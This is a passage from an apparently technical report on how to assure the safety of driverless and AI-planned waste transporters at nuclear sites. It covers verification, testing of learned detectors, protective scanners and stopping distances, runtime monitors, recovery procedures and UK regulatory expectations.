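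*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of checking to an illustrative inspection robot that visits four points in a nuclear store. The robot's controller slows it when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one. In both conditions, the controller ignores the operator's commands. The check covered all 209 states of the model and confirmed that the controller always has a possible next step and always responds to the same events in the same way.

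A second model adds probabilities, which the engineers have to supply. If they assumed a 1 per cent chance of the vehicle straying into a forbidden zone on each of four moves, the risk for the whole mission would be 3.9 per cent. The arithmetic is exact, but the result depends on the assumed 1 per cent.

Engineers also have to express each rule correctly. One formula in the second model is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. As printed, it only requires this to happen at some point in the mission, so a robot could ignore one warning, obey the next and still satisfy the formula. A separate check on the first model does cover every reading, but the error shows why an independent reviewer should read the formulas as well as the results.

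A robot can also follow a rule correctly even if the rule is bad. This robot stops where the radiation has just become critical and waits for someone to retrieve it. Whether that is right depends on how people would reach it and what dose they would receive.

Proving how a complete planner behaves with real sensor data is much harder. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) verified a small program that can override the planner, but not the planner itself. The program stopped a robot when an obstacle came within 5 cm, both in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory. The proof does not cover sensor processing, so it does not guarantee a stop if the scanner misses the obstacle. A heavy vehicle would also need to start braking much farther from the obstacle, because at 5 km/h it travels 5 cm in 36 milliseconds.

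### Components that learn from data

Engineers don't write explicit rules for how a neural network recognises a person, so little can be proved in advance. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) instead bases its assurance argument on how engineers specify, train and test the component. The method has six stages, shown here for a person detector.

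| Stage | What engineers would do for the detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | State what the detector contributes to safety, and where the vehicle will use it |
| Safety requirements | Limit how often it may miss a person at stopping distance, including in poor light |
| Data | Collect and justify images of people crouching, half hidden and in site clothing |
| Learning | Train the model and record why they chose it |
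| Verification | Test it on images that the training team has not used |
| Deployment | Test it with the vehicle's own cameras and computer, and plan for its mistakes |

Under AMLAS, SafeMove's developers would have to work out how many missed detections of people the site could accept, then collect images that could test whether the learned component stays within that limit. AMLAS organises this evidence but does not set a pass mark, and it covers only the learned component, not the whole vehicle. York's companion method, SACE, covers the vehicle in its surroundings. It encourages testing in simulation, although Hodge and colleagues say it gives little guidance on how to do so.

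Large collections of images can be weaker evidence than they look. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 3,000 images of one person in 100 seconds. If the detector finds the person in all of them, the result is closer to one successful trial than to 3,000. Misses can also come in groups, because a worker crouching behind a flask may be equally hard to see in every image.

Engineers often split one collection of images into a training set and a test set. Adelard warns that a test of this kind cannot show what the whole collection lacks. If the collection has no images of a worker in a full protective suit, neither set will contain one, and the model may still score very well. Adelard also advises against relying on the model's confidence scores during operation, because there is little evidence that they match the probability that the model is right.

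Engineers can infer less about untested cases from tests of a neural network than from tests of conventional software. If a conventional speed limiter works at 5 and 10 km/h, engineers can inspect the code and explain why it should also work at 7. A neural-network detector may recognise a person at 5 and 10 metres but fail at 7 for no reason that engineers can find. Adelard concludes that engineers cannot currently show that AI components are as reliable as conventional technology.

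### Running the planner silently

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a person drives while the planner receives live sensor data and the computer records what the planner would have done. Engineers later compare this record with what the driver did. This is probably the best way to collect realistic evidence without putting anyone at extra risk. SafeMove's human-driven trial had most of the necessary equipment, but its developers did not publish such a comparison.

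Engineers need to examine the cases where the planner and the driver disagree. If the planner would have braked and the driver did not, the planner may have mistaken a shadow for a hazard or detected a real one that the driver missed. The opposite case is more worrying, because the driver braked for something the planner would have driven towards. The driver is not always right, so someone has to review the recordings.

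The number of waste transfers would again limit how quickly a site could collect evidence. At the old rate of one a month, 3,000 silent journeys would take 250 years. A site could collect them faster by putting the same sensors on ordinary vans and lorries. Ten vehicles each making eight trips a day would complete 3,000 journeys in about eight working weeks. Much of the evidence about detecting people should apply to the transporter if its cameras sit at a similar height, but the evidence about braking and turning would not.

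Silent running cannot show what would have happened if the vehicle had followed the planner when the driver chose differently. If the planner would have turned left and the driver turned right, the cameras never record the road on the left. Pedestrians may also behave differently when they can make eye contact with a driver. Because a driver is still in the cab, silent running adds cost without reducing the driver's dose. A site therefore needs to decide in advance how much of it would be enough.

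### What 271 million driverless miles can show

No nuclear site could collect as much driving experience as the American robotaxi company Waymo, whose listed driverless mileage in five areas adds up to 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall. Based on the company's rounded figures, its cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

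An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million for people. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers had to make laborious adjustments because people usually report only the more serious crashes to the police, while companies must also report less serious ones.

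The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is therefore strong. But on 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway driving on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

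Waymo already knew that its cars were entering closed freeway work zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes an earlier pause in service in May and a June recall report that listed more than a dozen such entries. Service resumed later in the year, and the cars entered closed work zones again. Waymo said the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it would not have appeared in the company's crash statistics.

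The Waymo case is the clearest recent example of why a low accident rate does not validate a vehicle's decisions. The cars took the wrong action in a particular kind of place, and their very low average accident rate did not show it. That average also came mostly from driving elsewhere, since an earlier version of Waymo's safety page describes the human benchmarks as covering surface streets. Before the cars return to freeways, the state wants proof that they can reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. A nuclear licensee should ask for similarly specific evidence.

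Waymo's figures do not apply to a small fleet on one site, because a transporter is heavier than Waymo's cars, carries different sensors and meets different obstacles. At 250 two-kilometre transfers a year, matching Waymo's mileage would take about 870,000 years. Human drivers do not provide a good benchmark either, because a site where they make a dozen transfers a year may never have had a serious collision.

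The site has other advantages, though, because its engineers can list every stretch of road, limit the speed, and stop other traffic during a transfer. They can also require anyone who closes a road to tell the control room first. Construction will still be a problem at a site like Sellafield, where old buildings are demolished while new stores are built, but staff know far more about it in advance than a robotaxi company knows about construction on its routes.

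### When a change voids the evidence

*Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to a driverless car's code invalidates the statistical evidence gathered before it. On this view, the strictest one, a software update resets the count of failure-free journeys to zero. A site that ran one journey a day and updated its planner every month would never have more than about 30 failure-free journeys on the current version. The upper bound on the failure rate would therefore never fall below about 10 per cent, however many years the vehicle had been running.

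Engineers can keep earlier evidence after a change if they can show that the change does not affect it. Discarding it for every correction to a screen label would be excessive. Showing that the evidence still holds is easier when the map, the driving rules and the detector are separate parts. The next table is a reasonable starting point.

| Change | Evidence likely to survive | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
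| A new permitted stretch of road | Braking trials, most detector tests | Route proofs, an inspection on foot, and scenarios on that stretch |
| A retrained detector | Route proofs, braking trials | All detector tests, and every scenario that depends on detection |
| A heavier flask | Route proofs | Braking and turning trials, the simulator's vehicle model, and sensor views around the load |
| A new building beside the route | Braking trials | The map, position checks, and tests at the new blind corners |
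| A different onboard computer | Route proofs, if the software is the same | Timing tests, fault injection, and runs lasting days |

A retrained detector is the hardest case to validate. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the result, so retraining a detector to fix one kind of missed pedestrian could make it miss another. It expects any change to the training inputs to probably require complete revalidation. New lighting or protective clothing can also make the old test images unrepresentative, even if the software is unchanged.

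Automation can make it less work to repeat checks after a change. The system from Abeywickrama and colleagues reruns its probability checks whenever someone saves a changed rule, then rebuilds the corresponding part of the safety argument. It does not yet monitor the robot in service for broken assumptions; the researchers leave that to future work. At ANYbotics, all eight engineers named repeat testing after software changes as a good use of their simulated scenarios.

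Tests designed for one planner can miss problems in its successor. In a layout with two offset boxes, the newer ANYbotics planner never triggered the safety layer in tests designed around its predecessor. When Khatiri and colleagues generated new tests for the newer planner, 8.3 per cent of those in the same layout ended in a safety stop. After an update, a site should therefore rerun its old scenarios and also search for new ones.

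All this gives a site a strong reason to leave the planner unchanged for years. That may not be possible if security flaws need fixing, so it would help to keep the planner on a separate computer with as few outside connections as practicable. The layout is harder to keep unchanged, because scaffolding, a parked skip or a temporary barrier can put part of a route outside the conditions tested, perhaps for only a day. With one transfer a day, someone could inspect the route before each journey.

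## What stops the vehicle when its planner is wrong, and what happens next?

When the planner is wrong, the protective layer has to stop the vehicle. With the safety-rated scanners now on sale, this layer works well at walking pace and poorly at 10 mph. A stop does not always end the danger, because someone or something still has to recover a vehicle that halts in a shield door or with its load half raised.

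### The parts that can overrule the planner

The main sensor is usually a laser scanner that monitors a flat, horizontal protective field around the vehicle. The scanner stops the vehicle for any object it detects in that field, so it is much easier to test than a camera system trained to recognise people. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), which covers a series of trials on service robots, reports that a robot with a certified scanner passed its object-detection test. In a park-cleaning scenario, visual detection missed the thin leg of a charcoal grill.

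A scanner that monitors a flat field cannot detect a hanging cable or a person leaning in above that field. Some vehicles also have a foam or plastic bumper that triggers a stop on contact, as a last resort.

Speed monitoring stops a vehicle that goes too fast. It also lets the safety controller choose the size of the protective field. Neto explains that a smaller field at low speed avoids needless stops near walls and loading points. But if the controller chose the small field at high speed, the vehicle could not stop within it. The speed reading therefore has to come from safety-rated sensors, not from the planner.

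Door interlocks block movement until a door is in the right position, and emergency stop buttons let anyone nearby halt the vehicle. All these signals go to a safety controller, a small computer that is separate from the planner and can cut power to the motors. The separation matters because the planner's equipment is among the parts most likely to fail. A reliability study that Neto cites found that an AGV's most vulnerable parts were its drive unit, control software and battery.

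The brakes should apply when power is lost, so that a flat battery or a cut cable stops the vehicle. Machinery standards distinguish three kinds of stop:

| Stop | What happens | Use on a waste vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once, and the vehicle coasts unless brakes apply | Fallback when the motors or their controls have failed |
| Category 1 | The motors slow the vehicle, then power goes off | Probably best for a heavy load, if the motors still work |
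| Category 2 | The motors slow the vehicle and hold it, with power still on | Ordinary pauses; it does not count as an emergency stop |

The gentler controlled stop can also be the shorter one, according to Neto, because the motors help with the braking.

### How reliable the parts have to be

The older European safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, EN 1525, only required the detector to send a signal that enabled the truck to brake. The 2020 edition of the international standard, ISO 3691-4, requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or load touch a stationary person, as the testing company TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains. A manufacturer therefore has to assess the scanner, controller and brakes as one system.

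That edition lists 27 safety functions and sets a minimum performance level (PL) from ISO 13849-1 for most of the important ones. Each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone. The table combines the ranges and requirements that Neto sets out. The last column gives the average time between dangerous failures at the highest rate each level allows, assuming the vehicle runs day and night.

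| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Functions that need at least this level | Average interval at the worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Warning lights and sounds | About 1 year |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Parking brake control | 11 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Overspeed detection | 38 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Detecting people, braking, emergency stop, changing the protective field | 114 years |
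| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | None of the functions above | 1,140 years |

These levels apply to the whole chain, so a supplier who says that every component is PL d has not shown that the vehicle is PL d. The failure rates of the parts add up. If the scanner, the safety controller and the brake circuit each have 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, each is within PL d, but together they reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c.

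One uncertified part can also undermine an otherwise good protective system. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot with a protective system designed around highly rated sensors and controllers. The paper does not claim certification for the complete robot, because its stopping time depends on uncertified balancing software. A transporter does not need to balance, but its stopping time also depends on factors outside the protective system, namely its tyres, the floor and the load.

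With the protective layer, engineers need to prove much less about the planner. If the planner failed to brake for one person in 100, and the protective layer failed in one of every 1,000 such cases, the vehicle would fail to stop for one person in 100,000. This assumes the two fail independently, but fog could obscure both the planner's cameras and the protective layer's scanner. The scanner therefore has to detect when its view is obscured and stop the vehicle.

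Some wrong decisions would not trigger any function in the table. A scanner will not stop the vehicle if the planner sends a package to the wrong bay or parks it too close to another package of fissile material. TÜV Rheinland also notes that the 2020 edition sets no performance level for steering. A steering fault could therefore push a flask into a wall while all the listed functions were working, and at Darlington some walls were half an inch from the load.

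ISO's truck standard, *Industrial trucks* (2023), also does not cover the additional hazards of nuclear or ionising-radiation environments, public roads, or loads such as radiating materials. It doesn't apply to remotely controlled trucks either. A vehicle could therefore meet the standard without anyone having assessed what happens when it stops with a waste package aboard. The standard is still the best starting point for protecting pedestrians, but a nuclear site has to add its own analysis of the load and the building.

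### Can it stop in time?

The distance a vehicle needs to stop has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time of the scanner, controller and brakes, and a is the deceleration. This example assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², which is gentle enough for a heavy load. At 1.2 m/s, a normal walking pace, the vehicle travels 0.36 metres before braking and 0.9 metres while braking, about 1.3 metres in all. At 10 mph (4.47 m/s), it travels 1.3 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, nearly 14 metres in all.

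SICK, a German sensor maker, lists an outdoor safety scanner with a 4-metre protective field, and its *Safety beyond limits* (2021) describes another model with a 9-metre field. With the braking figures above, a vehicle could stop within the 4-metre field from up to about 5 mph and within the 9-metre field from up to about 8 mph. The safe speeds would be lower in practice, because the field must also allow for measurement error and worn brakes. SafeMove's trial ran at 5 to 10 mph, and at 10 mph neither scanner could have protected a pedestrian from a vehicle that braked this gently.

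The outdoor scanner also has a 40-metre warning field that can trigger the vehicle to slow down early, but this function is not safety-rated. If the warning failed at 10 mph, the vehicle would start to react only when the person was 4 metres away, and it would hit them at nearly 9 mph. The vehicle could in principle brake harder, but stopping from 10 mph within 4 metres takes a deceleration of about 3.8 m/s², more than a third of the acceleration of gravity, which might shift or topple the load.

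All of this assumes that the person stands still, as ISO 3691-4 does. TÜV Rheinland notes that people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path are outside the standard's scope. Another machinery standard, ISO 13855, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s to set the distance between a detector and a hazard. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that if the machine moves too, the two speeds add. The next table applies this to the transporter.

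| Speed | Time to stop | Stopping distance | Distance needed if a person walks towards the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.15 m | 1.2 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.8 s | 1.3 m | 4.1 m |
| 5 mph | 3.1 s | 3.8 m | 8.7 m |
| 10 mph | 5.9 s | 13.8 m | 23 m |

Even at walking pace, the distance in the last column is slightly longer than the outdoor scanner's range. Someone walking towards a slow transporter will usually see it and stop, but a person walking backwards with a hose may not. On shared roads, a site would have to keep the vehicle slow, keep people off the route during a transfer, or both.

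Deceleration also depends on the road. A 5 per cent downhill slope reduces it by about 0.5 m/s², from 0.8 to 0.3, which doubles the stopping distance at 1.2 m/s to 2.7 metres. Engineers should size the field for the heaviest load on the steepest and most slippery part of the route, or make the vehicle slow down there.

The vehicle may have to switch off part of its detection field near a docking point or door frame, because the building would otherwise trigger a stop. TÜV Rheinland gives a speed limit of 0.3 m/s while detection is off. At that speed the vehicle can stop in 15 cm, which is within the range of a decent bumper.

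### Monitors that veto a command

Unlike a scanner, which reacts to objects, a runtime monitor checks whether the planner's behaviour is acceptable and can refuse a command before it reaches the motors. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor in its report for ONR. Environment monitors check that conditions, such as the load's weight or the light level, are within the operating domain. Health monitors check for signs of trouble inside the AI component. Behaviour monitors check its outputs against fixed limits.

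Adelard's architecture divides the possible conditions into overlapping regions. In the safe region, nothing the vehicle does creates a hazard. In the effective region, tests and specifications show that the AI component does its job. The vehicle should normally operate inside both. A vehicle moving slowly along an empty, locked road at night would be safe, but it might be outside the effective region if nobody had tested its cameras in the dark. A vehicle driving at full speed towards a closed door in good light would be inside the effective region but outside the safe one. The monitor has to intervene in both cases, although only the second is urgent.

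For a transporter, a simple behaviour monitor could cap the speed so that the vehicle can always stop before the next boundary. Rearranging the stopping formula gives the highest permitted speed at a distance D from a closed door:

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

With the same braking figures, the limit is about 1.6 m/s two metres from the door and 0.7 m/s at half a metre. If the planner commands 2 m/s at either point, the monitor can reduce the speed or stop the vehicle. Calculating the limit needs no machine learning, so engineers can check every line of the calculation.

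However, the monitor needs a way to locate the door. If it takes the vehicle's position from the planner, an error of one bay will affect both. A floor code before each door would solve this if a separate reader wired to the safety controller scanned it. The site could use the same code to require a slow approach regardless of the map.

Rejecting a bad route before departure is better still, because the vehicle is then standing somewhere people have already judged safe. Adelard notes that conventional software can sometimes verify an AI system's output before anyone uses it, even when the software could not have produced that output. A small program could keep the brakes on unless every stretch of the planner's route is on an approved list and every door along it is available. Adelard accepts that tighter limits reduce the benefit of using AI, but losing some flexibility seems minor for a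 site with one transfer a day.

Health monitors are harder to justify. Adelard warns that they often depend on the component they are meant to check, and advises against relying heavily on software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It also doubts that monitoring could prevent every unsafe plan by a fully autonomous system, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions such a system might choose. The monitor could respond only once something was visibly going wrong. An enclosed space with fixed routes avoids much of this problem.

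### The price of stopping for nothing

Suppose a monitor checks the vehicle ten times a second during a 20-minute transfer, making 12,000 checks in all. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, about 11 per cent of transfers will include a false stop. At 250 transfers a year, that is about 28 false stops. Requiring three alarms in a row before stopping would prevent nearly all of them if the errors were independent, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time. In that time the vehicle travels 24 cm at walking pace and 90 cm at 10 mph.

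Most false stops should be short, because ISO 3691-4 allows a truck to restart by itself once the field is clear, after a two-second delay and a warning signal, if there is enough space around it. But some causes last longer. The outdoor scanner from SICK brings the vehicle to a safe stop when fog cuts visibility below 50 metres, according to Vision Systems Design's *Safety laser scanner from SICK designed for outdoor applications*. Stopping is right when the scanner cannot see, but Sellafield's all-weather vehicle could then be stuck on a road with a loaded flask for a whole foggy morning, so staff should check the forecast before it leaves.

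Frequent false stops also change how people behave. Adelard notes that operators may start to ignore a sensor that raises too many false alarms, even when an alarm is genuine. They may also look for ways to bypass it. When a stop does not clear, someone will often have to go to the vehicle, and a few such visits a year can expose workers to as much radiation as the driverless vehicle saves them.

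Automatic restart can also be dangerous, as the near miss with the two Australian mining trucks showed. A nuclear site could allow automatic restart after a brief obstruction, when nobody has been sent to the vehicle, and require a person to authorise restart after a longer one.

### Places where stopping is dangerous

If the only response to a fault is to cut power to the motors, a suspended load can fall. Neto points out that mechanical brakes have to hold it. The ITER requirements that Vale and colleagues quote define the safe state after a failure or an emergency stop as one in which the vehicle has stopped moving and is still holding its load. This prevents a drop but leaves a heavy object high up until someone lowers it. ONR's guidance on nuclear lifting counts attachments that anchor, fix or support a load as lifting equipment, so a transporter's lifting platform and the latches that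 hold a package on it would probably need the same scrutiny as a crane.

How often a vehicle would stop in a shield doorway depends partly on its radio link to the control room. An eight-metre vehicle crossing a one-metre-thick doorway at 0.3 m/s takes 30 seconds to clear it. If the link fails once in every ten hours of driving and the vehicle stops at once each time, about one crossing in 1,200 will end with the vehicle in the doorway. A site with 500 crossings a year could expect this about every two and a half years. Thick walls weaken radio signals, so the link might fail more often there.

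A stopped vehicle can also trap people. A transporter two metres wide leaves 25 cm on each side of a 2.5-metre corridor, and nobody in a protective suit could squeeze past during an alarm. Someone who presses an emergency stop button in that corridor could block their own way out. The site needs another exit, or has to clear people from the corridor before the vehicle enters.

The right response to a fire depends on where it is. The vehicle should carry its load away from a burning building beside the route, but if its own battery is burning, driving on could take the fire into a store full of packages. The vehicle's sensors therefore have to report where the heat is, and a person has to decide whether to move the vehicle. Wherever the fire is, brakes that lock when the power fails make it harder for firefighters to move the vehicle.

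Packages that generate heat can wait only a limited time without their usual cooling. A hypothetical five-tonne steel package that produces 1 kilowatt and loses no heat to the air would warm by about 1.4 degrees an hour, or 35 degrees in a day. This assumes that it takes about 500 joules to warm a kilogram of steel by one degree. A real package would lose some heat, but its centre could be much hotter than its surface. The licensee should calculate how long each type of load can wait and plan a recovery that takes less time.

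Engineers can address many of these problems by marking hold points along the route, such as a wide stretch of road or the space before a door, where the vehicle could stand for hours. The safety controller would not let it leave one until the way to the next was clear, the doors were in position and the battery had enough charge. After a minor fault, such as a lost radio link, the vehicle could continue slowly to the next hold point as long as its scanner and brakes still worked. That movement would then be a safety function too, so engineers would have to show that a faulty vehicle could do it reliably. This would probably be worth the effort in a shield doorway, but stopping at once is simpler on an open road.

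### The National Nuclear Laboratory's specification

The National Nuclear Laboratory wrote its 2023 AGV specification as part of a project to fully automate a nuclear store. The specification defines what the vehicle must do after several kinds of fault.

The specification separates the controller that directs the AGV's route from the safety controller. The safety controller receives signals from emergency stops and door interlocks, sets the size of the protective field, and can stop the vehicle or prevent it from moving. The AGV may drive automatically only when every safety signal is healthy.

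| Event | Required response | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless link lost during automatic driving | Stop, and no further automatic operation | Whether automatic driving can resume once the link returns |
| Power failure | Halt immediately and hold position | How far the vehicle may travel before it stops, and how people release it for towing |
| Object in the protective field, or excessive speed | Safe stop | Whether the vehicle restarts by itself |
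| Door interlock or external emergency stop | Stop, or stay where it is | What to do if the signal comes while the vehicle is in the doorway |
| Equipment failure with the load raised | People can lower the load by hand | Where they stand, and for how long |

The rule on lost communications is sensibly cautious and probably prevents the kind of surprise restart seen in the mine, provided that a brief return of the signal does not count as permission to move. The supplier and the laboratory would need to agree on that in writing. ITER's requirement for a restart without recalibration makes a remote restart easier, and it is compatible with the rule on lost communications if a person gives the command to restart.

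The most delicate clause allows people to drive the AGV manually with the scanner's protective field overridden, "under controlled conditions". Without the override, a vehicle that had stopped against a wall could never back away, because the wall would stay in the field. But the override removes the main protection for pedestrians just when a recovery crew is standing nearby.

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* describes a robot in a library scenario that had a target speed of 0.3 m/s when driving itself, but went faster under a person's remote control and exceeded the acceptable impact force. The laboratory's specification sets no speed for driving with the override on. A limit of 0.3 m/s, enforced by the safety controller, would match the truck standard's figure for driving with detection switched off. The vehicle should also move only while someone holds down a button.

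The specification also names no performance level for the protective field and no maximum stopping distance, although it requires certification for use around people. It calls for the supplier to describe the possible kinds of recovery and to state the average time between failures, but sets no minimum for that time. These gaps are reasonable in a request for a test-rig vehicle that might cost little and carry nothing radioactive, but the licensee would have to fill them before choosing a supplier for a vehicle in a working store. The laboratory noted that equipment for later use at Sellafield might have to meet further standards, which nobody had yet confirmed.

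### Getting the vehicle back

*KBS-3H Upgrading the deposition machine for the Multi Purpose Test* (Ojala and von Numers, 2015) describes a Swedish prototype built to lift very heavy packages of spent fuel on cushions of water and push them into horizontal tunnels. In tests between 2007 and 2009, the machine often jammed and could not free itself, because its software for handling and recovering from errors was unfinished.

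The screen did not show operators why the machine had stopped, so they learned to free it by trial and error, often reversing a few strokes in the hope that the load would balance again. In a radioactive tunnel, each of these attempts might have exposed someone to radiation. The operators' fault reports also contained guesses, which made the underlying problems harder to find. Engineers later added sensors, detailed logs and a new steering mechanism, and the machine placed all its components accurately in a full-scale underground test, but it remained sensitive to small changes in conditions.

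ITER's designers have planned for rescue from the start. Fusion for Energy's *Introduction to the Cask and Plug Remote Handling System* lists a dedicated rescue system for the casks, along with remote fault diagnosis and a live three-dimensional model of the equipment. A person stays in control of the transport throughout. *Recovery from failures of ITER blanket remote handling system* covers different equipment, used inside the reactor, and reports that a loss of electricity was likely. The researchers designed a tool that lets a rescue manipulator turn the failed machine's motor shafts from outside.

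The same idea would suit a waste transporter. External drive points for the lift, steering and brakes would let another machine operate them if the transporter lost power. Engineers at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, are refurbishing a radio-controlled trolley that has a manual brake release for emergency recovery, according to *Target Systems Handling* (2025). A manual release is cheaper than a rescue robot, but someone has to go to the vehicle to use it, and on a slope the vehicle could roll as soon as they release the brake.

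A simplified version of the ITER transporter now exists. Fusion for Energy's *The Cask Transport System, an automated vehicle ready for ITER assembly* reports that it lifted an 80-tonne dummy load in factory tests and drove through a fenced copy of the building's corridors. This version will help to assemble the reactor before there is any radiation, with operators nearby. The nuclear-grade version comes later, so the factory tests provide evidence about lifting and steering but don't address remote rescue.

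A licensee would need a written procedure for each part of the route. The US Department of Energy has long had one for its own waste packages, and DOE's *Recovery Guide for TRU Waste Packages* (2011) covers roles, types of recovery event and lifting equipment. For a driverless vehicle, a reasonable sequence would be:

1. Control-room staff find out where the vehicle is, what it is carrying and why it stopped. If there is a fire, a blocked exit or a package that needs cooling, they follow the emergency plan for that location instead.
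2. They check whether the cause has gone. If every safety signal is healthy and nobody has approached the vehicle, an authorised person may restart it remotely.
3. If it cannot restart, they lock it out through the safety controller and stop other vehicles nearby. Nobody goes near until a light on the vehicle confirms the lockout, and a returning radio signal must not be able to cancel it.
4. They measure the radiation remotely and estimate the dose for the whole job. If the estimate is above a limit agreed in advance, they use a rescue vehicle or add shielding before anyone goes in.
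5. The crew secure the load, then decide whether to lower it where it is or move the vehicle with the load still raised.
6. They drive or tow the vehicle to the nearest hold point. It returns to service only after someone has found the cause and checked the package.

The doses in the next table are invented to illustrate why the fourth step matters. They follow the inverse-square law for a small source. At one metre, the assumed dose rate is 0.1 mSv an hour from the closed flask and 100 mSv an hour from the unshielded box.

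| Task | People, time and distance | Closed flask (person-mSv) | Unshielded box (person-mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose and lock out remotely | No one nearby | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect from a distance | 2 people, 6 minutes, 5 metres | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| Secure and lower the load | 1 person, 15 minutes, 1 metre | 0.025 | 25 |
| Attach a tow bar | 1 person, 6 minutes, 1 metre | 0.010 | 10 |
| Tow to a hold point | 2 people, 20 minutes, 5 metres | 0.003 | 2.7 |
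| Total | | 0.04 | 38 |

The crew could recover the flask entirely by hand and receive very little radiation. With the unshielded box, the person who lowers the load would exceed the annual limit of 20 mSv after 12 minutes. In the earlier example, driverless transport avoided a net 9 person-mSv a year, not counting recoveries, so recovering one such box by hand would cancel more than four years of that benefit.

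The decision would therefore be easy for either of these loads, and the site could make it before the first transfer. It would be harder for a load in between, such as a box giving 5 mSv an hour at one metre. Recovering that box by hand would give the crew a collective dose of about 2 person-mSv, while a rescue vehicle might take a day to arrive and could also break down. Timed rehearsals would help the site decide such cases, provided that the crew practise with the vehicle's power off and its wheels at an awkward angle.

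## What do nuclear regulators and machinery law require?

UK nuclear law requires the licensee to show that the risk from a driverless waste vehicle is as low as reasonably practicable, but it sets no fixed threshold for the vehicle to meet. The regulators' recent work on AI suggests that the licensee should start by assuming the planner will fail. EU machinery law is more specific. It requires that a person be able to supervise an autonomous machine remotely, but not that they watch it all the time.

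### A goal without a method

British nuclear law mostly sets the outcomes a licensee must achieve and leaves the method open. So in principle, a licensee could replace a driven transporter with an AGV or an autonomous vehicle without waiting for a new rule.

Licensees usually show that their evidence is good enough by pointing to established good practice, such as ISO 3691-4 for a truck's scanner and brakes. But ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes good practice for AI in the nuclear sector as still emerging, without extensive use to validate it. A licensee that wants an AI planner to choose routes would therefore have to work out much of the safety argument for itself.

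Adelard explains that the safety argument for a computer-based safety system normally has two parts. The developers show that they followed good practice at every stage, and independent assessors then examine the finished system. Both parts are harder for a trained model, because good practice for developing AI soon goes out of date and assessors can do little with the model except feed it inputs and check the outputs. Conventional scanners, safety controllers and brakes have neither problem, which is a good reason to base most of the safety argument on them.

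### Robot arms in a glovebox

ONR and the Environment Agency first tried out these questions in a "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators and companies work through a possible use of a technology without making a decision about it. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, published in 2023, covers two applications. One was the inspection of reactor structures. The other was a robotic glovebox, which is closer to a driverless vehicle because the AI can move something hard enough to break a containment. (The University of York has also written a safety case for a robotic glovebox.)

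Technicians currently process highly radioactive material by hand in such boxes. The participants considered two ways of using robot arms instead. In the first, a person moves the arms remotely and the AI provides resistance when a collision is likely. In the second, the robot carries out whole tasks by itself while a person supervises from elsewhere.

The participants did not think anyone could yet quantify the reliability of the AI component, and they worried that trying would encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had failed. Where the consequences of failure are significant, ONR and the Environment Agency advise the user to set the AI's probability of failure to 1, at least until better methods exist.

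This assumption makes a large difference to a vehicle. In the earlier example, the planner and the protective layer together failed to stop for one person in 100,000. If the planner gets no credit, that becomes one in 1,000, and the protective layer would have to be 100 times more reliable to restore the original figure. That is at the most demanding end of SIL 4, far beyond what ISO 3691-4 requires of a truck's scanner.

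Keeping people off the route is much easier. If locked doors and good procedures meant someone was in the vehicle's path on only one transfer in 1,000, the vehicle would fail to stop for a person about once in a million transfers. At 250 transfers a year, that is once in 4,000 years, without relying on the planner.

The participants found a similar solution for the glovebox. The most important change was to replace it with a containment that could withstand any force the arm could apply in a fault. The equivalent for transport might be a flask and a shield door that could survive a collision at the vehicle's top speed, with the vehicle's motors geared so that it could not go any faster. The participants also suggested that a conventional system check the robot's movements one at a time.

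They recommended locking the AI algorithm and controlling any modifications. A model that keeps learning might conflict with current guidance on two nuclear site licence conditions, which cover operating instructions and modifications to plant. Learning from each journey would in effect modify the vehicle every time. Continuous learning might still be acceptable in a tool with no safety role, such as one that predicts tyre wear.

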